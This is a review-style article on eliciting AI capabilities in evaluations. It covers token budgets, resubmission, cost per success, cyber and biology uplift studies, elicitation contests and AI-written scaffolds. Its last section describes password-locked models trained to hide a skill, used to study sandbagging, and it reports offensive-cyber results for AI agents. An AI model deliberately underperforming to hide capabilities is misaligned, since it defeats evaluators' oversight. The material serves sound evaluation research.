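The 25% is also probably a relative increase. For Humanity's Last Exam, the post gives a rise of about 22% up to 5 million tokens, again starting from 1 million. A cumulative curve never falls, so the gain from 1 million can't be larger than the gain from 64,000, which was 11.9 points. Unless the post used a different selection of models or runs, 22% must mean 22% of the starting score. If the software figure works the same way, a 25% rise to the average final scores of about 66% and 67% would be roughly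 13 points, which is still substantial but about half the 25 points a reader might assume.

### Repeated answers and oracle feedback

Larger budgets helped partly because the models could submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of extra submissions separately by comparing success on the first submission with success on any submission in the same run. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

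| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |

On SWE-bench Pro, later submissions added 14.4 points, whereas raising the cap from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3. Nearly all the successful second and third answers must have come before 16 million tokens. An evaluator who allows 16 million tokens but only one submission, as the benchmark's public leaderboard does, would miss most of this gain. Two evaluations with the same model, scaffold and token budget can therefore differ by more than 10 points if only one of them allows resubmission.

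Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain from resubmission. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to five possible answers and has no idea which is right. With one attempt, it has a 20% chance of being correct. If it is told each time it is wrong, it can keep trying until it finds the right one. The benchmark then records the question as solved, but a person who asked the same model would usually get a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions because a model could try every option.

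Success rates in runs without feedback also benefit from information that a user would lack. The evaluator knows which answers are correct and counts a run as a success if it contains one, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one, and not at all on SWE-bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had found it. A small pilot suggested that a model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

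Like pass@k, a score with oracle feedback is realistic only if the user can recognise a correct answer. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a patient who asks for medical advice has no similar way to tell whether the answer is right. The five-answer example would also be realistic if the user could test each answer with little effort.

Repeated submissions give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and checked a sample of its grades with two stronger models. In that sample, GPT-4o-mini had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so its errors probably lowered the scores slightly.

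HealthBench's grader was much noisier. Its scores were typically off by about 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and were as likely to be too high as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but they do so only when scores are averaged. Taking the best of several noisy scores favours answers that the grader happened to overrate. HealthBench's gains from repeated answers may therefore be partly an artefact of grading errors.

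### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can also divide a fixed number of tokens among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to compare one run at the full token cap with ten runs at a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. The gains were 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 on both SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. The largest gain was 28 points on HealthBench, but it again depends on taking the best of several noisy scores.

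Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only when each run has enough tokens to make progress on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per run. On SWE-bench Pro, ten runs overtook one only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens. Below that, one long run did better because an agent needs many steps to read the code, make a change and test it.

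The newest models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found evidence in favour of splitting on open-ended tasks, in which an agent can keep improving its best result. Its experiments included Claude Code and Codex on four such benchmarks. After the scaffold had summarised the agents' history a few times, they improved no faster than they would have by repeatedly starting afresh, and more parallel sessions worked better as budgets grew. The best way to divide a budget depends on the task, so an evaluator who tries only one division may under-elicit the model even with a large total budget.

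### Security tasks solved only after 10 million tokens

AISI had found signs of this before the larger experiment. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports a joint test with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' security skills. Each organisation ran part of its private task set on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, limits they described as 10 to 50 times the usual ones.

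About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds 3 points, the next 3 points need another 20 million and the 3 after that another 40 million. Each further gain therefore costs more, but single runs were still inexpensive. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. The expense comes from repeating runs across many tasks. At $10 a run, five runs on each of the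 71 tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 per model.

The joint test had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it covered only security tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that even within security, extra computing helped with capture-the-flag tasks but not in the same way with defensive work such as investigating alerts, where success depended more on how carefully the agent used its tools. METR had also found little benefit from a larger budget when it tested Opus 4.5 on software tasks in Claude Code.

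Extra tokens can't fix a mistake that ends a run early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable programs, and many ran out. Some did much better without the limit, but most still fell short for other reasons. One agent decided its workload contained 49 items when it contained millions. It submitted 49 answers and finished with nearly all its budget unused.

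### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task tends to grow with the time a skilled person would need. AISI compared the two across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks, using the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task. As a rough guide, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

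AISI describes the relationship as a power law, with tokens proportional to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. By that rule, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) found a steeper relationship between models' time horizons and the number of reasoning tokens, in which a tenfold longer horizon took about 15 times the tokens. The rate is uncertain, and individual tasks vary widely around it.

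A token cap limits the time horizon an evaluation can measure. If an agent uses 3 million tokens for every hour of human work a task requires, a cap of 2.5 million prevents it from finishing any task longer than 50 minutes, however capable it is. A cap of 50 million raises that limit to almost 17 hours. Suppose an older model can handle tasks of up to 30 minutes and a newer one can handle tasks of up to 8 hours. The newer model's horizon is 16 times as long under the higher cap but appears only 1.7 times as long under the lower one, which restricts only the newer model. A low cap can therefore hide progress between models as well as lower individual scores.

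AISI estimated that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on its security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the higher cap and 67 to 91 days with the lower one. Both are much shorter than AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, which also used the lower cap. The choice and age of the models can therefore change the estimated trend at least as much as the cap does.

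The 14-hour figure is less certain than the general finding. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in this suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take 8 hours or more. If the suite has not changed since, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI tested and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. Its later estimates use a statistical method that penalises extreme values, which can produce a number where the earlier method could not, but the data behind that number are still limited.

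AISI had deliberately kept the low cap, knowing that it understated what models could do, because it kept horizons measurable and comparable over time. Even under the low cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Measuring these models properly requires longer tasks as well as larger budgets.

Something besides the budget must have caused some of the models' failures. If the budget had been the only limit and tokens were exactly proportional to human time, a budget 20 times as large would have made the horizon 20 times as long. The horizon became only about seven times as long.

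AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, and the paper's results support this for some kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a model's release date and how steeply its curve rose once it had started to solve tasks. A value of 1 would mean that each newer model had a steeper curve than the one before it. The correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, 0.20 on SWE-bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each of the main benchmarks had only six models, so even the correlation of 0.60 is a weak result.

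Which model scores highest can also depend on the budget. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the leading model changed with the token limit on all three benchmarks tested. Models given the same budget may also use different amounts of it. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Some of the weaker agents used so many tokens on small circuits that they had little room to use more on large ones.

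### Choosing a budget by cost per success

An evaluator with a limited budget needs a way to decide where to stop. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. In one of its examples, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run. A success therefore cost about $224 on average, which many criminals could afford, even though a 1.7% success rate sounds like near-total failure.

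AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several token caps. If the cap is very low, almost no runs succeed, so the cost per success is high. Raising the cap lowers the cost as more runs finish. Beyond some point, the cost rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong.

In an invented example, an evaluator runs one task 100 times, and tokens cost $1 per million. Five runs succeed after 5 million tokens, 15 after 10 million, five after 20 million and one after 50 million. The other 74 fail and use all the tokens the cap allows.

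| Cap (tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | $500 | $100 |
| 10 million | 20 | $975 | $49 |
| 20 million | 25 | $1,775 | $71 |
| 50 million | 26 | $4,025 | $155 |

Successes are cheapest with a cap of 10 million. A cost-conscious attacker would choose that cap if failed attempts had no consequences, and it is also sensible for an evaluator who wants to know how much an attack would cost.

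The budget with the lowest cost per success is less suitable for finding out what the model can do at all. In the example, the 10-million cap misses six of the 26 successes. The problem is worse when an evaluator calculates one cost per success for a whole set of tasks, because easy tasks can make the cost lowest at a budget well below what hard tasks need. The tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens would have had no successes at that cap, and so no cost per success to calculate. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by calculating the cost separately for the hardest tasks, as AISI and Irregular did.

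Even when no run has solved a task, the failures give some information about the cost of solving it. Irregular recommends stating how much money the evaluator spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2. If n independent runs all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence, provided n is not too small), so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. For example, a hundred failed runs at $1 each would make a cost per success below about $33 unlikely, but would not rule out $50.

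The measure counts money as the only loss from a failed attempt. But an intruder attacking one well-guarded target may alert its defenders with the first failure. In that case, the success rate on the first attempt matters more than the average cost of an eventual success.

### What a small budget bought

Even a very small budget can raise a score considerably. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* what an attacker could gain from eight hours on one H100, a processor used for AI. They put the cost at under $36. The attacker had an openly available model with 32 billion parameters and no help from outside experts or stronger models.

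The agent began with a 58% success rate on 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF. The researchers tried allowing more attempts and more steps per attempt, having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, fine-tuning it on its own successful runs, and having it redesign the scaffold's workflow. Within a $36 budget, the best result was a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline, which would put the success rate above 81%.

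Some of these methods also change the prompt, the scaffold or the model, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to computing alone. The baseline also allowed only one attempt, while the best results allowed several. Rewriting the prompt worked better than trying again, although it needed only one extra call to the model per attempt. More attempts and more steps also helped, but with diminishing returns. Agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, and in those cases extra steps did not help.

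The researchers fine-tuned the model on 33 of its successful runs. Longer training improved its single-attempt score on the tasks those runs came from, but also made its answers more alike. When given many attempts, the longer-trained model did worse than the one trained less.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has stopped. They also recommend separate assessments for targets that an attacker can reset and targets that remember earlier attempts. Someone who has copied a program can attack it repeatedly on a private computer. A login page that locks the account after several failures allows few attempts, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks. That preparation uses more computing, and most of the gain available for $36 came from methods that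 require repeated attempts at the same target.

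## Studies in which the person or system doing the eliciting varies

Better scaffolds and larger budgets raise scores, but somebody has to choose them and notice when they aren't working. A direct test of that skill would give the same model, tasks and budget to elicitors of different ability and compare their results. The closest studies so far observe people using models, compare teams in a contest, or have AI systems do the elicitor's job.

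### Novices and technical users attempting cyberattacks

Uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without AI. Their participants are users rather than evaluators, but they also have to get useful work out of a model.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical users with some security background. Half had chatbot access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack.

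Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. Most of the study's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, as expected with so few people. Even if the participants had split evenly into two skill groups and all attempted the easiest chain, each group would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With completion rates near one half, the margin of error would be about 22 points on each gain and about 31 points on the 13-point difference between them.

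Even if the larger gain among novices is real, it may reflect how little they could do alone rather than how well they used the models. AI helped them most with the first questions in each chain, many of which technical users could presumably answer unaided.

Results from a contest run by the security-training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Over the same three days, the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Expertise may matter more when directing an agent than when asking a chatbot for first steps. But the figures come from the organiser, and this was not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may also have differed in other ways.

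RAND later tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the operator did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding.

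| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Tool | Chatbot | Claude Code |
| Operator | Novices and technical users | RAND's researchers, with simple prompts |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |

The model, the tool and the operator all changed between the two studies, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. The tool could matter a great deal, because a chatbot user has to run the suggested commands and report the results, which a scaffold would do automatically. Separating the tool's effect from the model's would require running the 2025 models in Claude Code or giving participants the newer models as chatbots.

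Other results suggest that the 2025 models could have done better as agents. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering GPT-5 in live security contests with newly written challenges. In one of the year's hardest contests, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. But GPT-5 had completed none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, even with a Linux machine and security tools. It is therefore unclear whether an agent tool alone would have been enough for RAND's harder chains.

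Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems likely given how simple the prompts were, although no novices took part in the re-test. One agent also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, so its time and cost were lower than they would have been on a fresh system.

### Novices compared with models working alone

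An uplift study can reveal more about elicitation if it also tests the models without a human user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons risk. Novices had either internet access alone or internet access plus several leading models, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI.

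Yet models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The models alone received only a standard prompt with the question and the possible answers. A novice who pasted in the question and accepted the model's answer might therefore have scored higher than most participants, with much less work.

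These differences do not measure user skill alone, because participants could choose among many models, some weaker than others, whereas the comparison often used the model that turned out to do best by itself. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% and the models alone averaged 41.1%.

By their own accounts, about 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too little trust may partly explain why people did worse than the models alone. A novice who cannot judge a technical answer may reject a correct one. But participants may also have deferred more when the models gave clear and convincing answers, which were perhaps more often correct.

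Participants were also poor judges of which kinds of help mattered. Only 12% named error detection as the most useful kind, although AI access increased the share of responses with a major correction by an estimated 37 percentage points. Participants most often chose explanations, but AI access had no significant effect on how often they explained things independently.

Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception to the models' advantage. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that people add value on less structured questions. However, a few participants had found the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this benchmark early. Leaked answers may explain some of the novices' lead.

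The study also provides little information about how much users differ from one another. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 participants, who could program, typically did one coding task each.

In laboratory work, it is harder to tell whether poor results are due to the user or the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices carried out biological procedures in a physical laboratory. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would be. The researchers offer two explanations, which may both be true. Novices may not have known how to get the best from the models, or benchmarks may exaggerate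 how useful the models are for practical work. Adding a group of novices trained in elicitation would help to distinguish between these explanations, because if training made little difference, poor use of the models would be a less likely explanation.

### Open contests as a search for good elicitors

Novices' results are a poor guide to what a skilled elicitor can achieve. Palisade Research tried to find skilled elicitors by opening two security contests to outside teams with AI agents. It held both contests with Hack The Box in March 2025, and *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results.

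The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges over 48 hours and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade chose challenges that agents could solve without connecting to another machine. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges, and about two-thirds required such a connection. The table shows how many challenges each agent solved, with its place among all teams in brackets.

| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans, of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, of 62 |
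|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Outside team | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | Outside team | 19 (30th) | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Outside team | 19 (33rd) | did not enter |
| Cyagent | Outside team | 18 (34th) | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Outside team | 14 (65th) | did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
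| Aider | Palisade | did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

React&Plan came from the project in which Palisade solved 95% of its InterCode-CTF tasks. Palisade had used it to choose challenges, aiming for a set that AI would solve about half of. React&Plan solved 70% of them, but four other agents solved 95%. An evaluation that relied on React&Plan would have missed five challenges that other agents could solve.

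Palisade could have found this out without outside help, because one of those four agents was its own, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt for capture-the-flag tasks. Trying a second scaffold would have shown most of what the outside teams showed in this contest.

The teams' working hours are hard to relate to their results. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold and Imperturbable's developer had spent 17, but both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so any advantage from the extra hours could not be measured. Imperturbable also built on existing work, combining Claude Code with a modified version of EnIGMA. Its developer mostly adjusted the prompts to stop the model from guessing the hidden string, make it inspect the task before planning, and point it to tools it could use easily.

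In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. Petrov and Volkov attribute Palisade's poor results to a harness that was not designed to interact with external machines. That would have left about 21 challenges the harness could attempt, of which Claude Code solved five. The gap is therefore clearer evidence of the effect of a missing feature than of a general difference in skill.

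Petrov and Volkov also used this contest to estimate a time horizon. They found that AI could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. If they had used only Palisade's agents, which solved between two and five challenges, their estimate would probably have been much shorter.

Both contests gave every team the same challenges and deadline, but Petrov and Volkov describe several agents without stating which model each one used. Differences between teams' results may therefore come from the model as well as from skill, hours spent and tools.

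Evaluators rarely know in advance who will be good at elicitation, which is the argument for offering prizes. Palisade invited 14 groups to the first contest, including nine start-ups that specialise in AI for attacking systems. Only two groups accepted, and neither was a start-up. Three of the five outside teams that competed, including the CAI team, had contacted Palisade on their own.

The pass@k formula applies to teams as well as to attempts. If each team independently has a 20% chance of finding a setup that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five teams and 89% with ten. The benefit of adding teams is probably smaller in practice, because teams often start from the same tools, as Palisade and Imperturbable did with Claude Code, and may overlook the same things. The best of many entries may also have scored well partly by luck, so the sponsor should retest the winner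 on new tasks.

A contest's prize money can understate the cost of the work behind it. The whole $7,500 would have paid CAI's developers only $15 an hour for their 500 hours. The contest was affordable because teams brought agents they had already built or could adapt quickly. A sponsor who needs an agent for an unfamiliar kind of task may have to pay much more. Model developers may also be unwilling to give an unreleased or dangerous model to anyone who enters.

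Restricting the competition to trusted teams avoids that last problem. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly events at which government teams used advanced models to search public code for security flaws. The organisers gave the teams access to the models, let them make their own tools, and each week built on the approaches that had worked best. Sharing methods spreads good ideas quickly but makes it harder to tell how much any one team's skill contributed.

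### Effort and skill in time-horizon estimates

Unequal effort can distort comparisons between models as well as between teams. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and listed better elicitation among the ways to improve its results. If extra tuning lengthened one model's horizon by a hypothetical 25%, that model would appear about 2.3 months further along the trend (7 × log₂(1.25)). METR's later comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex found little difference, so the actual effect may be small for models that already work well in METR's scaffold.

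Even a record of the hours spent on each model would not show what the engineers knew or how well they chose what to fix. Researchers need scores from several points in the process, preferably on held-out tasks, to estimate the effect of effort, and several engineers who work for the same length of time to estimate the effect of skill.

Time horizons also depend on the skill of the people whose times define each task's length. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt software fixes from one of METR's own projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. A model that makes this fix would be credited with completing a 5-minute task or an 81-minute task, depending on whose time METR uses.

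### AI systems as elicitors

When an AI system does the eliciting, researchers can repeat the same job many times and vary how much the system reasons. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked "builder" models to write scaffolds for a weaker "target" model. The tasks came from four sets of questions about what characters in a story or scene know, believe or want. Each builder received the same instructions and 195 sample questions with answers, which it could use to test and revise its scaffold. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 hidden questions.

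The main target was GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 48.8% with a simple prompt and no scaffold. Each builder worked in one or more of three coding products (Cursor, Claude Code and Codex), with three repeats in each combination. All builders except Opus 4.7 used only their highest reasoning effort. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's average score with each builder's scaffolds.

| Builder | Reasoning effort | Target's score (%) |
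|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | highest | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | extra-high | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | highest | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | highest | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | medium | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | highest | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | low | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | highest | 68.1 |
| Codex 5.3 | highest | 67.5 |
| Grok 0.1 | highest | 56.3 |

This experiment separates skill from effort better than the human studies do. At their highest effort, the builders' average results ranged from 56.3% to 87.5%, a spread of 31 points. Changing only Opus 4.7's effort changed its result by 14.5 points. Opus did about 5 points better than Sonnet 4.6 when both used their highest effort, but 10 points worse when only Opus dropped to its lowest.

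More thinking helped, but the number of times a builder tested its scaffold on the sample questions had almost no relationship with the final score (a correlation of 0.17). Better builders needed only a few revisions because they made better guesses about what was wrong. At higher effort, Opus also wrote longer programs with more rules for particular kinds of question.

The coding product made less difference. Eight builder configurations ran both in Cursor and in the product from the builder's own developer. Using the developer's product raised the score by an average of 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With Opus, the difference depended on effort:

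| Opus 4.7's effort | Cursor (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Medium | 77.0 | 81.6 |
| High | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Extra-high | 84.0 | 87.2 |

Claude Code was worse at low effort and better at the other three levels. Qian and colleagues suggest that a builder needs enough reasoning to take advantage of a product's features. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

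Results varied even when the same elicitor used the same tools. The standard deviation between repeats averaged 3.6 points, and in one combination the best and worst runs were 20 points apart. The largest differences occurred when a builder wrote fixed rules for answering questions, because one mistake in a rule could affect hundreds of answers. Scores on the sample questions predicted the final scores well, so an evaluator could build two or three scaffolds and keep the one that scored best on those questions.

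Five builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger target that scored 76.1% without one. Their scaffolds raised its average score by 11.0 points, compared with 26.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model had more room to improve, though, and the gains were similar as a share of the points each model had missed, at 46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from one benchmark, BigToM. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, the scaffold lowered Gemini's score, mostly on questions it already answered well.

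Some of GPT-5.4-mini's large gain came from its very low score without a scaffold. It scored 41.2% on MMToM-QA, where each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Scoring below chance suggests that many failures came from the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. Every scaffold built for this model included a way to enforce the answer format.

A more serious problem is that the best scaffolds often did not use the target model much. In GPT-5.5's best run, which scored 91.2%, ordinary program code answered 86% of the questions. In one Opus run, which scored 87.9%, code answered essentially all of them. That score measures how well Opus could write a program for these benchmarks and gives almost no information about the target, GPT-5.4-mini. Qian and colleagues do not consider this cheating, since their aim was to improve results on the task. But in an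 evaluation of the target's own capability, calling the whole gain elicitation would be misleading.

Scaffolds that answered more questions in code tended to score higher, although the scaffold from one of Sonnet's runs scored 87.0% while answering only 46% of the questions in code. Some of the difference between builders therefore reflects programming skill rather than skill at drawing out another model's abilities. A fairer test of elicitation would require the target model to produce every answer.

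UserHarness, a scaffold that people had designed for this type of question, still did slightly better than the best automated run, raising GPT-5.4-mini to 93.9%. Two of the researchers had also worked on UserHarness, and the comparison does not control for the time people had spent on it. It therefore shows that the automated runs had not reached the highest possible score, but not whether people or AI systems are better at eliciting capability with the same effort.

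### The missing experiment with expert teams

No published study appears to have randomly assigned comparable expert teams to elicit the same model under equal conditions. Such an experiment would fix the model version, practice tasks, starting tools and computing budget. Each team would work without seeing the others' methods, and the organisers would score its set-up on held-out tasks after, say, 10, 40 and 100 hours. Comparing the teams' scores after the same number of hours would show how much the choice of team matters, and tracking each team's scores over time would show the effect of effort. Comparing teams with different levels of experience would test whether skill explains the differences between teams.

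The expert time required is an obvious obstacle. With n teams, the standard deviation s of their scores has an uncertainty of roughly s/√(2(n − 1)). That is about 35% of s for five teams and 16% for twenty. But twenty teams working 100 hours each would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one expert, to study one model on one set of tasks.

Contests already meet some of the conditions for testing elicitation skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university event where participants attempted 17 new challenges through the same AI assistant, while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges separately. The assistant offered several models, so randomly assigning each participant to one of them would bring the event closer to such a test. RAND could also reuse its existing challenges, giving new participants Claude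 Code and randomly assigning them either a 2025 model or a newer one. This would separate the effect of the model from that of the tool and show whether technical users still have an advantage when an agent runs the commands.

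## Tests on models with a capability hidden on purpose

Even if many expert teams failed to raise an ordinary model's score, an evaluator could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or the teams had failed to elicit it. Some researchers get around this by hiding a skill themselves. They train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then test how much of that performance evaluators can recover without the password.

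The score with the password gives them a target. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure recovery as

R = (elicited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score).

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, R is 0.75.

### Recovering a password-locked skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to copy a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. The trained models therefore imitated the weaker one by default but kept their own ability. The password was the innocuous sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

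The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of many academic subjects. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, or demonstrations.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations recovered little more than four did. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

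Poor demonstrations worked less well, no matter how many the researchers used. Training a locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised its scores above Llama's own but often left them far below the target. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. On the code-explanation task, even training on correct reference answers left scores well short of the target. Answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate worked much better, so the choice of demonstrations caused at least part of the shortfall.

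An evaluator without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. In one version, each of 50 rounds had the model write 640 answers, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B was so bad at the problems that there were few correct answers to reward. The researchers also had difficulty getting PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to work, though another team might have had more success with it.

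### A lock that resists more methods

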